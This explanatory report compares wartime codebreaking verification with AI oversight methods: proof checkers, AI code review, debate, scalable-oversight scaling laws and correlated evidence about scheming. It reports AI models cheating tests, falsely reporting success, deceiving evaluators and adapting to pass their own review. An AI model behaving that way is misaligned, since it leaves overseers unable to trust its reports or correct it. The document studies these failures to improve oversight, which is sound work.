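Lean's developers had long advised people to run important proofs through several independently written checkers, since two programs are unlikely to share a bug. There are now 36 such checkers. Breitner also wrote con-leche, the checker that took just over three minutes on the Riemann proof. It comes with a formal proof, based on set theory, that it can never accept a false theorem.

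These checkers can also fail to either accept or reject a proof. An older version of con-leche returned no result for the Riemann proof because it could not handle one of the definitions, and another checker reached its step limit on five of the 175,187 files until Sutherland raised the limit. Both problems were easy to recognise and fix. By contrast, a bombe with a short circuit could run past the right key without any sign of a fault.

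### AI code review

Few programs come with a formal statement of everything they should do, so developers run tests and read one another's changes. OpenAI trained a version of its coding model, Codex, to do some of this reading. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe how the company uses it in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. By October 2025 the model was reviewing more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside OpenAI. At five minutes each, the figure used in the earlier examples, reading them would have taken people over 8,300 hours a day.

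The reviewer writes comments on possible bugs, and a developer has to decide whether each one is right. Trębacz and colleagues wanted it to make only comments for which this value is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a correct comment saves an hour of later work, checking any comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten minutes. A comment is then worth making if it has more than about a 21 per cent chance of being right. If checking takes an hour, even a comment that is certainly right only breaks even. But if the bug would have taken ten hours to fix later, an hour of checking is worthwhile when the comment has more than about an 11 per cent chance of being right.

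In a talk, Trębacz (2025) described several comments on her own code that she first thought were wrong. She realized the reviewer was right only after an hour of close study. Experienced engineers hired by OpenAI to grade comments also found it hard to judge code that they had not written and did not maintain.

OpenAI chose to let its AI code reviewer miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers ignore a tool that wastes their time. During training, where a program scores the model's code, OpenAI instead tries to catch as many mistakes as possible, because false alarms do little harm when no person reads them. The reviewer caught more serious bugs and raised fewer false alarms when it could access the whole codebase and run the code than when it saw only the changed lines.

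| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Changes written entirely by Codex that received comments | 36% |
| Comments on Codex's changes that led the author to alter the code | 46% |
| Comments on people's changes that led the author to alter the code | 53% |
| Reactions to comments that were positive | over 80% |

A comment that led to no change may still have been right, because the author may have postponed the fix or thought the problem too small. The figures also leave out bugs the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues report, without giving a number, that fewer changes needed repairs after developers had accepted them. This is better evidence that the reviews prevented mistakes.

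They also tested how much computation a review needs. The reviewer found a large share of the known serious bugs using a small fraction of the computation it had taken to write the code. Finding one flaw takes less searching than writing a whole program that works. However, when they reduced the computation, the reviewer's performance fell faster on code written by the model than on code written by people. The test included only bugs that someone had already found, so it could not show how much computation the reviewer would need to find new ones.

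The same model writes the code and reviews it, so it may overlook its own habitual mistakes, or learn during training to write code that passes its own review. OpenAI watches for this by comparing how often comments on the two kinds of code lead to changes, and it regards the rates, 46 and 53 per cent, as similar. This is weak reassurance, because if the model missed a bug both when writing and when reviewing, it would leave no comment and neither percentage would change. Trębacz also saw developers starting to treat a clean review as proof that the code was safe. By then the model was reviewing every change to OpenAI's internal code.

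### Debate

Many answers can't be tested the way code can, by running it. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. Each system has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge should need to examine only the point on which they still disagree.

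Suppose one system gives a total for 1,024 payments, a second system disputes it, and the judge has time to look up only one payment. The first system has to give a separate total for each half of the list. If the overall total is wrong, either the two halves do not add up to it, which the judge can see at once, or at least one of their totals is wrong too. The second system picks a half whose total is wrong, and the first has to divide that half again. After ten rounds one payment remains, and the judge looks it up.

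Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that debate between ideal players greatly extends what a judge with limited time can decide. Working alone, such a judge can check solutions to problems in the class NP, but a debate lets the judge settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only a few pixels of each image. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four. This showed that an opponent can stop a debater from misleading a judge with selected evidence. The debaters could not invent pixels, though, and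 debaters who argue in words can make false claims.

### Obfuscated arguments

OpenAI then tried debates between people and found a weakness, which Beth Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate Update: Obfuscated Arguments Problem* (2020). In the payments example, the honest side could always tell which half was wrong. But a dishonest debater can build an argument so long that it must contain a flaw, but neither side can find it without a great deal of work.

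For example, a computer can quickly establish that a large number of the sort used in RSA keys is not prime without finding its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater nevertheless claims that a 1,024-bit number of this sort is prime, and so has no divisor between 2 and its square root. When challenged, the debater splits the range in two and claims that neither half contains a divisor. The honest debater knows that one half does contain a divisor, but not which. Narrowing the range to a single number takes about 512 rounds, and the chance of guessing correctly every time is 1 in 2⁵¹². The honest debater can win reliably only by factoring the number, which would take at least 500,000 core-years.

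In this case, the judge could run the quick test. Other questions have no such test, and the judge sees a long argument in which the opponent cannot point to a mistake. A judge who rejected all such arguments would reject many true conclusions, because an honest argument about a hard question can also be long and difficult to check.

Researchers disagree about how soon obfuscated arguments will matter. One, commenting on the forum post *linkpost introducing superalignment*, thought they were a big part of what would stop debate from working for ever more capable systems, but saw little sign that they would cause practical trouble with systems only modestly better than people.

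### Prover and estimator

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras changed the rules so that the honest side does not have to find the flaw:

1. The prover divides its main claim into smaller claims that would support it.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover chooses one of these claims and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
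4. The two repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps that must all be right, and the estimator suspects that one is wrong but cannot tell which. It can give each step a 99.9 per cent chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all are right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the argument no longer establishes its conclusion. A dishonest prover could win only by showing that a particular estimate is badly wrong, but it does not know where the flaw is either.

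The guarantee that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent holds only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities do not reverse the conclusion. The 1,000-step argument is unstable, because raising the probability of each step from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent raises the probability that all the steps are true from 37 to 90 per cent. Even if every step were true, the prover would struggle to show that the estimates were a tenth of a percentage point too low. An honest prover therefore needs a stable argument, such as one with several separate lines of support. Nobody knows how many important questions have such an argument. The theorem also assumes ideal players, and trained models may play less well.

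### How oversight changes with the gap in ability

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels, David Baek, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues estimated how well a weaker system can oversee a stronger one, which cannot be learned from a theorem about evenly matched debaters. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a more capable opponent and measured ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A player rated 400 points higher should win about ten games out of eleven.

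"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" (2025) tested language models of different strengths in four games between an overseer and an opponent, and plotted skill at each game against general ability. In the paper's model, skill stays flat while a system is too weak to play properly, then rises linearly with general ability, and levels off once the system has mastered the game. Oversight gets easier as both sides improve if general ability raises the overseer's skill faster than the opponent's, and harder if the reverse is true.

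Engels and colleagues then considered a chain of overseers. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted model for the next step. More steps make each gap smaller, but every step has to work. If each has a 90 per cent chance of success, a chain of four succeeds only 66 per cent of the time. With the best number of steps, they calculated these chances of overseeing a system rated 400 points above the first overseer:

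| Game | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding hidden enemies | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code, about finding a deliberate flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The chances fall further as the gap grows. Even the best result is little better than a coin toss, which would be unacceptable for a dangerous system. The percentages come from simplified games played by models available in early 2025, so they are a poor forecast for any particular system. The differences between the games are more useful. Debate succeeded about five times as often as the search for a hidden flaw in code, so a method that works for one kind of task may be nearly useless for another.

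### Correlated evidence

The researchers knew who had won each of these games. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers research in which there may be nobody who knows whether a result is correct. The team works at the UK's AI Security Institute and includes Irving, who had helped develop both forms of debate. The paper examines a plan to have AI systems do alignment research, which tries to make AI behave as its developers intend. Each generation of systems would help establish whether the next was scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a goal of its own.

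Developers cannot safely test a possibly dangerous system by giving it the chance to do serious harm. They have to use indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much it reveals about the system. Bowkis and colleagues call such judgments "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" because they have no clear criteria for success and people's opinions about them are systematically unreliable.

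Human researchers make the same kinds of mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems' mistakes to be harder to notice. Training rewards work that reviewers approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Some will also be unlike human errors. For example, a system might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being examined that it is in a test. Current models already misreport their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent of samples.

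Correct papers can also add up to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming. If each paper cuts the odds of scheming tenfold, it is worth 10 of Turing's decibans. Together the papers are worth 100 decibans, enough to reduce even odds of scheming to one in ten billion, only if they are independent.

Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that this theory has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, a scheming model would pass all ten tests as easily as a harmless one. A scheming model therefore has about a 10 per cent chance of producing ten reassuring papers, so together they provide only about 10 decibans of evidence against scheming. The chance of scheming is then about one in eleven, and another hundred papers based on the same theory would hardly reduce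 it.

Lean's users reduce the risk of undetected checker errors by running several checkers that different people wrote in different languages. Many copies of one AI model doing research lack this independence, because they share the same training and probably many of the same blind spots. Human reviewers also share biases.

Debate does not yet solve the problem. It breaks a question into parts and, in its original form, combines the answers by deduction. A safety assessment has to combine probabilities, and the result depends on how the errors in the parts are related. Some parts also require judgment, such as deciding how much can be learned about a real model from an experiment on a deliberately flawed one. Bowkis and colleagues still think dividing the work is useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole.

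One proposal is for developers to map the dependencies between pieces of evidence, as engineers sometimes do in safety cases for other technologies. Another is to test oversight methods on questions that experts can answer but other people cannot. Non-experts would use a method to judge AI work on these questions, and researchers would compare their verdicts with the experts'. This would measure how much the method helps, but only on questions that the experts can answer.

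The paper is an argument about what could happen and does not measure how often AI-written safety research is wrong. Its reasoning is most convincing for the final decision to release a system. In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes, as they did with the aether that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light, but developers who wrongly decide that a dangerous system is safe may not be able to correct the mistake.

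## How far the codebreaking record applies to AI oversight

Plans to have AI systems do alignment research assume that people can judge the results more easily than they could have produced them. This was true of wartime keys such as Enigma settings, which took rooms full of machines to find but only a few lines of readable German to confirm. Researchers disagree about whether it is also true of research, or of the decision that an AI system is safe.

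### Whether checking is easier than producing

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), the alignment researcher Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued that evaluating work is easier than generating it in many fields. A programmer may struggle to find a bug in a large program. But if an AI system points to the faulty line and gives an input that makes the program fail, the programmer can quickly confirm the bug. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play in, and customers can choose between smartphones they could not build.

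Leike allowed for some exceptions from cryptography. Encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature. An audience member objected that digital signatures work the other way round, because they are very hard to produce without the secret key but anyone can verify them. Leike agreed, and the objection helped his case by removing one of his exceptions. It also shows that things can be designed to be easy to check, since cryptographers invented digital signatures so that strangers could verify them.

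Leike cared most about the claim that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to produce. He argued that otherwise people with good ideas would be unable to convince others, and the field would have to wait for everyone to have the same idea independently.

Leike had proposed a version of this plan earlier in a post called *A minimal viable product for alignment*. One critic in the discussion expected the opposite problem, that people would be convinced too easily because an informal argument can look good and still contain hidden flaws. The critic cited the history of philosophy and of cryptography as evidence. Another commenter replied that there was "basically no question" that recognising a good cipher is easier than inventing one, and that the same is true of attacks.

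The critic answered with the example of AES. Cryptographers had to discover many methods of attack before they knew what a good cipher must resist, and the critic guessed that designing AES took perhaps a tenth as much effort as learning this. Nobody can yet prove that AES is secure. If cryptographers ever learned to recognise a secure cipher with certainty, producing one would be trivial by comparison.

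The two commenters were measuring different kinds of effort. Reviewing one more cipher takes little effort for someone who already knows the attacks, but the critic also counted the effort of discovering them. In the formula used for codebreaking, that discovery counts as setup, which is worthwhile if it serves many later checks. Alignment researchers are still doing much of their setup.

Deliberately flawed code raises a further doubt. Entrants in the Underhanded C Contest write short programs that look innocent but do something malicious, and in some winning entries the trick is hard to find even for a reader who knows there is one. Defenders of Leike's view reply that good testing would catch most such programs. A saboteur has to get past the reviewers and also cause a particular effect, and software companies already cope fairly well with careless or hostile employees.

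This is a good reply for ordinary software, where tests resemble normal use. It is weaker when reviewers do not know what kind of flaw to look for. NSA influenced the substitution tables in DES without explaining why, and outsiders could not tell whether it had strengthened or weakened the cipher. More than a decade later, academics discovered a powerful new attack and found that the tables resisted it. Cryptographers soon saw that whoever chose the constants in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NSA helped develop, might be able to predict its output. Evidence that the agency had taken advantage of this emerged more than five years later.

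### Finding a flaw and showing that there is none

A codebreaker needs only one key, and can tell it is the right one because it produces sensible text. The cipher's designer has to show that no attack will work, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet. German reviewers tried to show this for Enigma and wrongly concluded that its weaknesses were only theoretical.

An overseer can be in either position, depending on the task. The comparison in this table is this report's own inference, as are the comparisons with wartime practice in the rest of the section.

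| Overseer's task | What would settle it | Closest position in codebreaking |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a bug | One input that makes the program fail | A codebreaker with a key that works |
| Grading an answer | A test or proof, if one exists | A codebreaker with a short message, which several keys may turn into plausible text |
| Certifying a system as safe | Showing that no situation it will meet leads to serious harm | A designer who has to rule out every attack |

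Leike's example of the bug belongs in the top row, where his principle is strongest. But a program can still have bugs after reviewers stop finding them. *Testing v. informal reasoning* quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, and argues that this doesn't make informal reasoning more important than testing. The Enigma reviews, which relied on reasoning, support that argument.

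In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that models are better at producing results that look real than results that are real, so checking is now the bottleneck. The two main attacks that Claude Mythos Preview found in 2026 show that how hard an answer is to check depends on its form. Anyone could check the HAWK attack by running it, but the attack on seven-round AES would take at least 2⁸⁹ operations, and Green was unsure whether its claimed speed-up was real.

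In *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, Nasr and Carlini checked their attack on 7-round AES without running it. They proved that the right key would always pass the attack's test. It was harder to show that wrong keys would nearly always fail, so they used both a Lean proof and an exhaustive search of small cases. They then ran the whole attack on a miniature AES with a 24-bit key. Trying all 16.8 million keys would have been easier, but the run showed that the parts of the attack worked together. They also timed the two basic operations that the full attack would repeat. These checks answer much of Green's doubt, although the estimate of the total time still depends on multiplying those times by numbers far too large to test.

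A research proposal may allow none of these checks. One commenter on Leike's post illustrated the problem with invented numbers. Of all possible texts of a certain length, suppose 2²⁰⁰ are alignment proposals that look promising to a reviewer, and 2¹⁰⁰ of those would actually work. A proposal picked at random from the promising ones then has one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of working. More careful reviewing helps, but not enough:

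| Review | Proposals that still look good | Chance that one of them works |
|---|---|---|
| Quick rating during training | 2³⁰⁰ | 1 in 2²⁰⁰ |
| One expert for a day | 2²⁵⁰ | 1 in 2¹⁵⁰ |
| One expert for a month | 2²⁰⁰ | 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ |
| One expert for five years | 2¹⁵⁰ | 1 in 2⁵⁰ |

This is the same kind of calculation as Shannon's estimate of how many wrong keys give plausible text. Five years of review eliminates 150 bits' worth more bad proposals than the quick rating does. An Enigma codebreaker could eliminate 150 bits' worth of wrong keys with about 48 more letters of ciphertext, because each letter provides 3.1 bits.

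However, the calculation is a poor estimate of the danger. Another commenter pointed out that it applies equally to proposals written by people, which are not nearly so hopeless. How the author arrived at a proposal matters, because nobody writes one by choosing at random from everything persuasive. Reviewers know much more about how human researchers think than about how AI systems do.

In the same discussion, Leike distinguished two versions of his claim. The strong version is that people without help can avoid accepting any bad alignment proposal, which he thought was probably false. The weaker version, about which he was fairly optimistic, is that people with AI assistance can evaluate proposals better than they can generate them with the same assistance. The weaker version would be enough to make AI research assistants useful, but not to certify a system as safe, because someone who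 is better at evaluating proposals than generating them can still miss a critical flaw.

Cryptographers certify a cipher by letting many people attack it and trusting it if they all fail. Their failure is stronger evidence if they were likely to find any flaw that existed. If a review would find an existing flaw nine times out of ten, a clean result provides 10 of Turing's decibans of evidence that the cipher is sound. Nobody knew how likely a review was to find a flaw in HAWK, whose expert reviewers had missed its hidden symmetry. According to Anthropic, researchers completely broke SIKE, another candidate for a post-quantum standard, in an hour on a laptop. Green thinks too few people have studied even the older public-key problems for anyone to be certain that no better attacks exist.

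A cipher designer at least finds out about a successful attack. In *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics*, a former intern in a software company's cryptography department describes a colleague who invented a random number generator and was so confident in it that he rejected advice to use an established one. The intern had no experience of attacking such systems but quickly found a way to attack this one, and the colleague gave up. The former intern argues that such "clean attacks" are rare in AI alignment, where a critic can show that an idea has a strange consequence and its author can simply accept that consequence. If so, someone certifying an AI system may be worse off than the Enigma reviewers, who could have learned of their mistake from a single decrypted message.

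With formal proof, certifying that a system is safe would mean finding one thing, a proof, which a program could then check. The proof would need an exact definition of "safe". One commenter on Leike's post argued that evaluation is easy in mathematics and physics because their main concepts have robust definitions, while those in alignment still do not. Another replied that a good definition is easier to recognise than to invent. That may be true, but the Lean proofs of 2026 depended on definitions that mathematicians had already examined for years.

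### Advantages that overseers have

Wartime codebreakers mostly had to work with whatever the enemy transmitted. An overseer of an AI system is in a much stronger position, because they can give the system any input, run it again thousands of times and examine the numbers inside it. When cryptographers test a modern cipher, they usually assume the attacker has similar access and can choose messages and see how the cipher encrypts them.

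*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a late 2025 essay by an Anthropic researcher, presents interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as especially promising. A more capable model may get better at behaving well during a test, but it is less clear that it would get better at doing so without thinking about the test. Inspecting a model's internal workings could therefore remain useful after tests of its behaviour stop being reliable.

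Having access to a system does not mean that people understand it. The French saw no use for the Enigma manual, but Rejewski had equations in which he could use information from the documents he received. AI overseers can see every number in a model but have few such equations, so the value of their access depends largely on progress in interpretability.

Overseers can also choose how to build a system and what form its work must take. Enigma's reflector helped the codebreakers by accident, but AI developers can deliberately make a system's work easier to check, for example by accepting a theorem only with a Lean proof. *Can we safely automate alignment research* recommends starting with research that experiments or formal methods can check, then using the results to help automate more conceptual research.

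Counting only results that are easy to check may leave out the most important work. Leike wrote on X that most alignment research is "not very crisp" and takes research taste to evaluate. For this reason, his team had its automated researchers work on scalable oversight, hoping that progress there would let them take on vaguer problems. If developers count only easily checked results, they will probably get many more of them, whether or not those results help with work that is harder to check.

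Finally, overseers can afford to reject good work. A bombe that passed over the right key had missed the only one there was, whereas a developer who turns down a sound proposal can ask for another. Leike made this point in the discussion of his post: accepting nothing bad matters much more than accepting everything good, because extra computation can replace what was lost. Suppose a system writes 100,000 proposals, of which 1,000 are good:

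| | Lenient check | Strict check |
|---|---|---|
| Share of good proposals accepted | 90% | 10% |
| Share of bad proposals accepted | 1% | 0.01% |
| Good proposals accepted | 900 | 100 |
| Bad proposals accepted | 990 | about 10 |
| Chance that an accepted proposal is good | 48% | 91% |

The strict check rejects 900 good proposals but is still far more useful. This holds only if stricter checking excludes bad proposals at a higher rate than good ones. A reviewer who demands more polish, for instance, may not exclude any bad ones.

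### Advantages that codebreakers had

Codebreakers could fail often without losing much. A failed bombe job used up machine time, and there was soon another key to look for. By contrast, a developer who releases a dangerous system may not get a second chance. If each decision to release a system independently has a 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that a hundred such decisions are all right is only 37 per cent.

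Most mistakes in oversight can be fixed later, such as a missed bug in an ordinary program, so the codebreakers' tolerance of failure makes sense for everyday checking. Developers can also practise for decisions they cannot reverse. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* recommends experiments on models trained to have a known fault. Researchers can test whether their methods find the fault, although a method that finds an artificial fault may miss one that arose by itself.

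Codebreakers also knew when they had succeeded, because the message became readable. The same essay identifies the lack of such confirmation as the main difficulty in overseeing a system more intelligent than its overseers. According to the essay, people could still understand what the models of late 2025 were doing by reading the record of their work. The AES result of July 2026 was already harder to check, although checking was slow because expertise was scarce, not yet because the result was beyond human understanding.

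Overseers can create some confirmation for themselves. In his 2023 talk, Leike described a method in which researchers add a subtle flaw to a real answer from an AI system. Reviewers then see either the original or the flawed version, chosen at random, some with help from an AI assistant. Because they know where the flaw is, the researchers can measure whether the assistant helps people find it. In an experiment with summaries, people found more flaws when they could read model-written criticisms.

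The Americans who checked bombe stops did something similar when they disconnected one link of a menu to check that the machine stopped where it should. Their test was more reliable because they knew exactly how a working bombe would behave. Members of Leike's audience pointed out that reviewers might learn to spot signs of tampering instead of real flaws. Leike also acknowledged that people tend to introduce flaws that are fairly easy to find. The results are therefore most informative about the kinds of mistakes that researchers already know how to imitate.

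### Opponents that adapt to the check

German operators did not know about the bombe, so they could not adapt their messages to it. An AI system can adapt to its overseers even if nobody intends it to, because training favours whatever they approve of. A commenter on Leike's post noted that proposals written by people may contain honest mistakes but have not been selected for looking secure when they are not.

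This is probably the most serious difference between the two cases, and it puts the overseers at a disadvantage. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike gives several examples of models that cheated or deceived their evaluators, but he still considers the problem increasingly solvable.

How much adaptation undermines a check depends on how thorough the check is. One of the more optimistic commenters thought that fooling a reviewer is easier than doing good work when the review is short, but that good work soon becomes easier in a long review where well-informed critics point out holes, though this varies with the subject. Another suggestion was to train models to imitate existing alignment research instead of rewarding them for high ratings, which would weaken the incentive to produce work that only looks good.

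Overseers can also keep some checks out of training. The American bombe detachment similarly kept one link of a strong menu for the checker alone. AI developers could reserve a test, but they would have to resist retraining a system until it passed. Suppose a safe system always passes the reserved test and a dangerous one has a 10 per cent chance of passing by luck. A pass at the first attempt then provides 10 decibans of evidence that the system is safe. If the developers retrain the system after each failure and allow up to ten independent attempts, a dangerous system has a 65 per cent chance of eventually passing, and a pass provides less than two decibans.
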